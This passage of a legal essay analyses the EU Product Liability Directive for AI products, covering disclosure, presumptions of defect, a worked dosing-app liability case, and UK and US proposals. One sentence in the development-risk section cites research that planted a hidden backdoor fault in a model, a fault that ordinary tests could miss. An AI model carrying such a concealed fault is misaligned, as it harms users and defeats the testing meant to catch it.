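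Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation, because the developer may have to pay for behaviour it could not foresee.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It can no longer do so if the defect lies in software under its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It can be liable for a faulty update or for not supplying an update needed for safety. If the owner negligently fails to install a security update, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

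Poor cybersecurity can also make a product defective. If a criminal exploits a weakness that the product should not have had, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

It is less clear when a wrong output shows that a system is defective. A patient whose eye disease IDx-DR missed would have to show that the test was less safe than the public could expect, not only that it was wrong about her. An error rate that a regulator had examined and accepted would help the manufacturer. The patient would have a better case if the software had become much less accurate since the trial.

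If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it failed to do so. The first Epic Sepsis Model missed most sepsis cases at Michigan, which would be hard to defend in a system meant to warn of sepsis. Releasing a better version would not be enough to prove that the first was defective.

Under the Directive, software is a product and information is not, so an app that calculates the wrong dose can be defective, but an e-book that gives the wrong dose is not covered. Courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot that only gives written advice like the app or like the e-book, much as the court in *Garcia* had to separate an app's design from its content.

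### Proof when nobody can explain the system

An injured person rarely has the test results or logs she needs to prove a defect. Under Article 9, if she sues and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its records and make them easy to understand.

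Germany goes further by letting courts also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sues an app company could therefore obtain test results from the developer of the underlying model, unless the developer can withhold them as trade secrets.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

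| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

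The company can rebut each presumption. The last one matters most for opaque systems. The preamble's example is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant does not have to explain those workings or show how they make the case harder to prove, but must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Behavioural evidence can be enough for that. Suppose 3 in 1,000 users of a defective symptom checker end up in hospital, compared with 1 in 1,000 similar users of a version without the defect. If nothing else distinguishes the claimant from the other patients, the chance that the defect put her in hospital is roughly

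(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67%.

A court that normally requires a high degree of probability might find that figure too low and reject her claim, but under Article 10 it could presume the causal link if it considers the link likely. The provision may change little in Ireland, where claimants usually need to show only that something is more likely than not. The calculation requires comparable groups of users, and the claimant will probably need the company's data to find them.

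Countries disagree about how far these presumptions go. According to the preamble, they should not reverse the burden of proof, but Jones Day reports that Sweden thinks they do in practice. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there would need to show only that proof is difficult. The Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether countries can drop the word.

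#### Why a missing log matters

If the law requires a product to record its operation and the product cannot, the court can presume that it is defective. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so this presumption applies only where other safety rules require logs.

The court can also presume a defect if the company has a log and fails to disclose it as required. If the Directive had applied in *Benavides*, the court could have presumed that the car was defective because Tesla failed to hand over the crash data, though the plaintiffs would still have had to establish causation.

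It is less clear what should happen if a company lawfully deleted its log before anyone sued. The AI Act normally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The Directive requires a company to disclose only evidence it has, so the deletion may not trigger the presumption. But the company would have lost what might have been its best evidence against the other presumptions. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises medical companies to preserve evidence about safety, performance and decisions.

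### A health-advice model, an app and a clinic

Suppose a developer sells a model that gives adults general health advice. An app company retrains it to recommend doses of medicine and sells it under its own name, with instructions to use it only for adult patients. A clinic uses the app for a six-year-old and gives her the dose it recommends, which is far too high. She suffers €600,000 of damage.

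The app company is a manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. It would also count as one because it substantially modified the model without the developer's involvement, giving it a new purpose and creating a new hazard. The company can argue that the clinic ignored the instructions, but clinics treat children, so it was probably foreseeable that one would use the app for a child. The public might also expect a dosing app to ask for the patient's age. If the app was defective, the company owes the girl the full €600,000, however careless the clinic was.

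The developer's liability depends on where the fault came from. If the original model already tended to ignore a patient's age, it was a defective component, and the developer is strictly liable along with the app company. The girl can recover the full amount from either. If the retraining caused the fault, the developer can escape liability by showing that its model probably did not have the fault when sold. It loses that defence if it authorised the retraining, because the retraining then counts as within its control. Making retraining technically possible probably does not count as authorisation.

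The clinic is not strictly liable, because it neither made nor modified the app. The girl can sue the clinic under national negligence or medical malpractice rules, and its failure to follow the instructions would be strong evidence against it. The clinic could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the app and then put it into service, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act.

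| Party | If the original model had the fault | If unauthorised retraining caused the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strictly liable | Not strictly liable |
| App company | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |
| Clinic | Liable only under national fault rules | Liable only under national fault rules |

Suppose the fault was in the original model, the app company pays the girl, and a court later assigns 50% of the responsibility to the clinic, 30% to the app company and 20% to the developer. National law governs how the app company recovers the other shares. If it can recover them in full, it gets €300,000 from the clinic and €120,000 from the developer, and bears the remaining €180,000. If the clinic is bankrupt, the manufacturers have to cover its share, and the girl keeps her compensation.

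A contract between the two companies can change this result. The Directive lets an app company waive its claim against a small software supplier, roughly one with fewer than 50 staff. With such a waiver, the app company would bear €300,000. If the developer is instead a large company whose contract caps its liability at €60,000, and national law upholds the cap, the app company would bear €240,000. Large AI developers can therefore pass some of the cost to their business customers, even though they cannot limit what they owe the girl.

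If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer of the defective model or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. This matters because many leading AI developers are American.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the manufacturer controlled the product. This development-risk defence does not depend on what the manufacturer knew or whether anyone could explain the defect. If testing the app on children's cases would have revealed the excessive doses, the defence fails, even if no expert could say which computations produced them.

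The defence is more plausible for a hidden fault like the one Hubinger and others planted, which ordinary tests could easily miss. But better methods of looking inside models could make more such faults discoverable and narrow the defence. A developer that retains control of a model through updates would have to keep up with these methods.

Countries may remove the defence in some circumstances. Finland's draft law omits it, according to Jones Day, while Sweden and Germany have kept it so that insurance prices stay predictable and companies still have an incentive to innovate. Hungary has limited its use for medicines.

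The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program without charge is not liable for defects in it, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial activity. An AI company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services might also be acting commercially, and a model with a restrictive licence might not count as open source.

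### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people like the girl sue a careless clinic. According to the description reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI. It would have made negligence easier to prove without making deployers strictly liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

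National law therefore governs most claims against deployers, as well as claims by businesses and claims for purely financial loss. The girl could use the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions against the app company, but her claim against the clinic would depend on her country's law.

Italy has filled part of the gap with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree lets courts order the disclosure of logs and other evidence in any civil claim for damage from the use of an AI system. If the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes causation unless the defendant rebuts it. The injured person can also sue the defendant's insurer directly. An Italian clinic that ignored a high-risk system's instructions could face the presumption of causation once the AI Act's duty to follow them applies.

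The break-in at Hugging Face has revived the debate over the withdrawn directive. In October 2026 the Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines do not compensate victims, and the product liability rules would not help Hugging Face because it is a company. A person injured in a similar incident might also have no claim under those rules, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

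### Which countries have passed the law

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, and 13 countries, including France and Spain, as reporting no significant progress. Germany had also finished by then. It published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not yet published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

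These delays matter because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. Until her country passes a law implementing the Directive, she has to use its existing rules, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. She may also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States

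Great Britain still applies a 1987 law based on the old directive, while Northern Ireland must adopt the new one under its post-Brexit arrangements. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing the British rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms as products. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way of sharing risk when the evidence presents exceptional difficulties. One such difficulty, according to the review's terms of reference as quoted by Freshfields, is that "AI is opaque even to experts or AI developers". The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late in 2027.

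In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or unreasonable danger. If it had applied in *Raine*, OpenAI could not have avoided the product liability claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

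Like the Directive, the bill would treat a company that substantially modifies an AI system much as it treats the developer. But it would also make deployers liable for intentional misuse, which could include the clinic's use of the app on a child. According to National Law Review, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, while the Directive applies only to new products. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

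### Whether strict liability deters useful products

Industry's main objection is that companies may withhold useful products if they have to pay for harm they took every reasonable precaution to prevent. Suppose a free symptom checker gets 100 people a year to hospital in time to avoid serious harm, while a defect seriously injures five others at a cost of €200,000 each. The company has to pay €1 million in compensation and receives nothing for helping the other 100 people. It might withdraw the app, even though its users would be worse off without it.

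Supporters of strict liability reply that the developer is usually best placed to find and repair a defect, and can insure against any that remain. In Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". If the symptom checker's developer could remove the defect for €500,000, an annual bill of €1 million would give it good reason to. If it could not, it could cover the bill by charging each of its 500,000 users €2 a year. If the developer did not pay, an injured person would bear €200,000 alone.

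The objection is therefore strongest for free products and for small companies that cannot get insurance. The lack of a cap on compensation also makes it harder to insure against a flaw that affects many users. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

The reply is convincing for defects that better testing could have found, but liability gives a developer less reason to prevent a defect that nobody could have discovered. For such a defect, liability can only determine who pays for the harm. Under Finland's draft law the manufacturer would pay, while in Sweden and Germany the injured person would bear the loss unless she had another claim.
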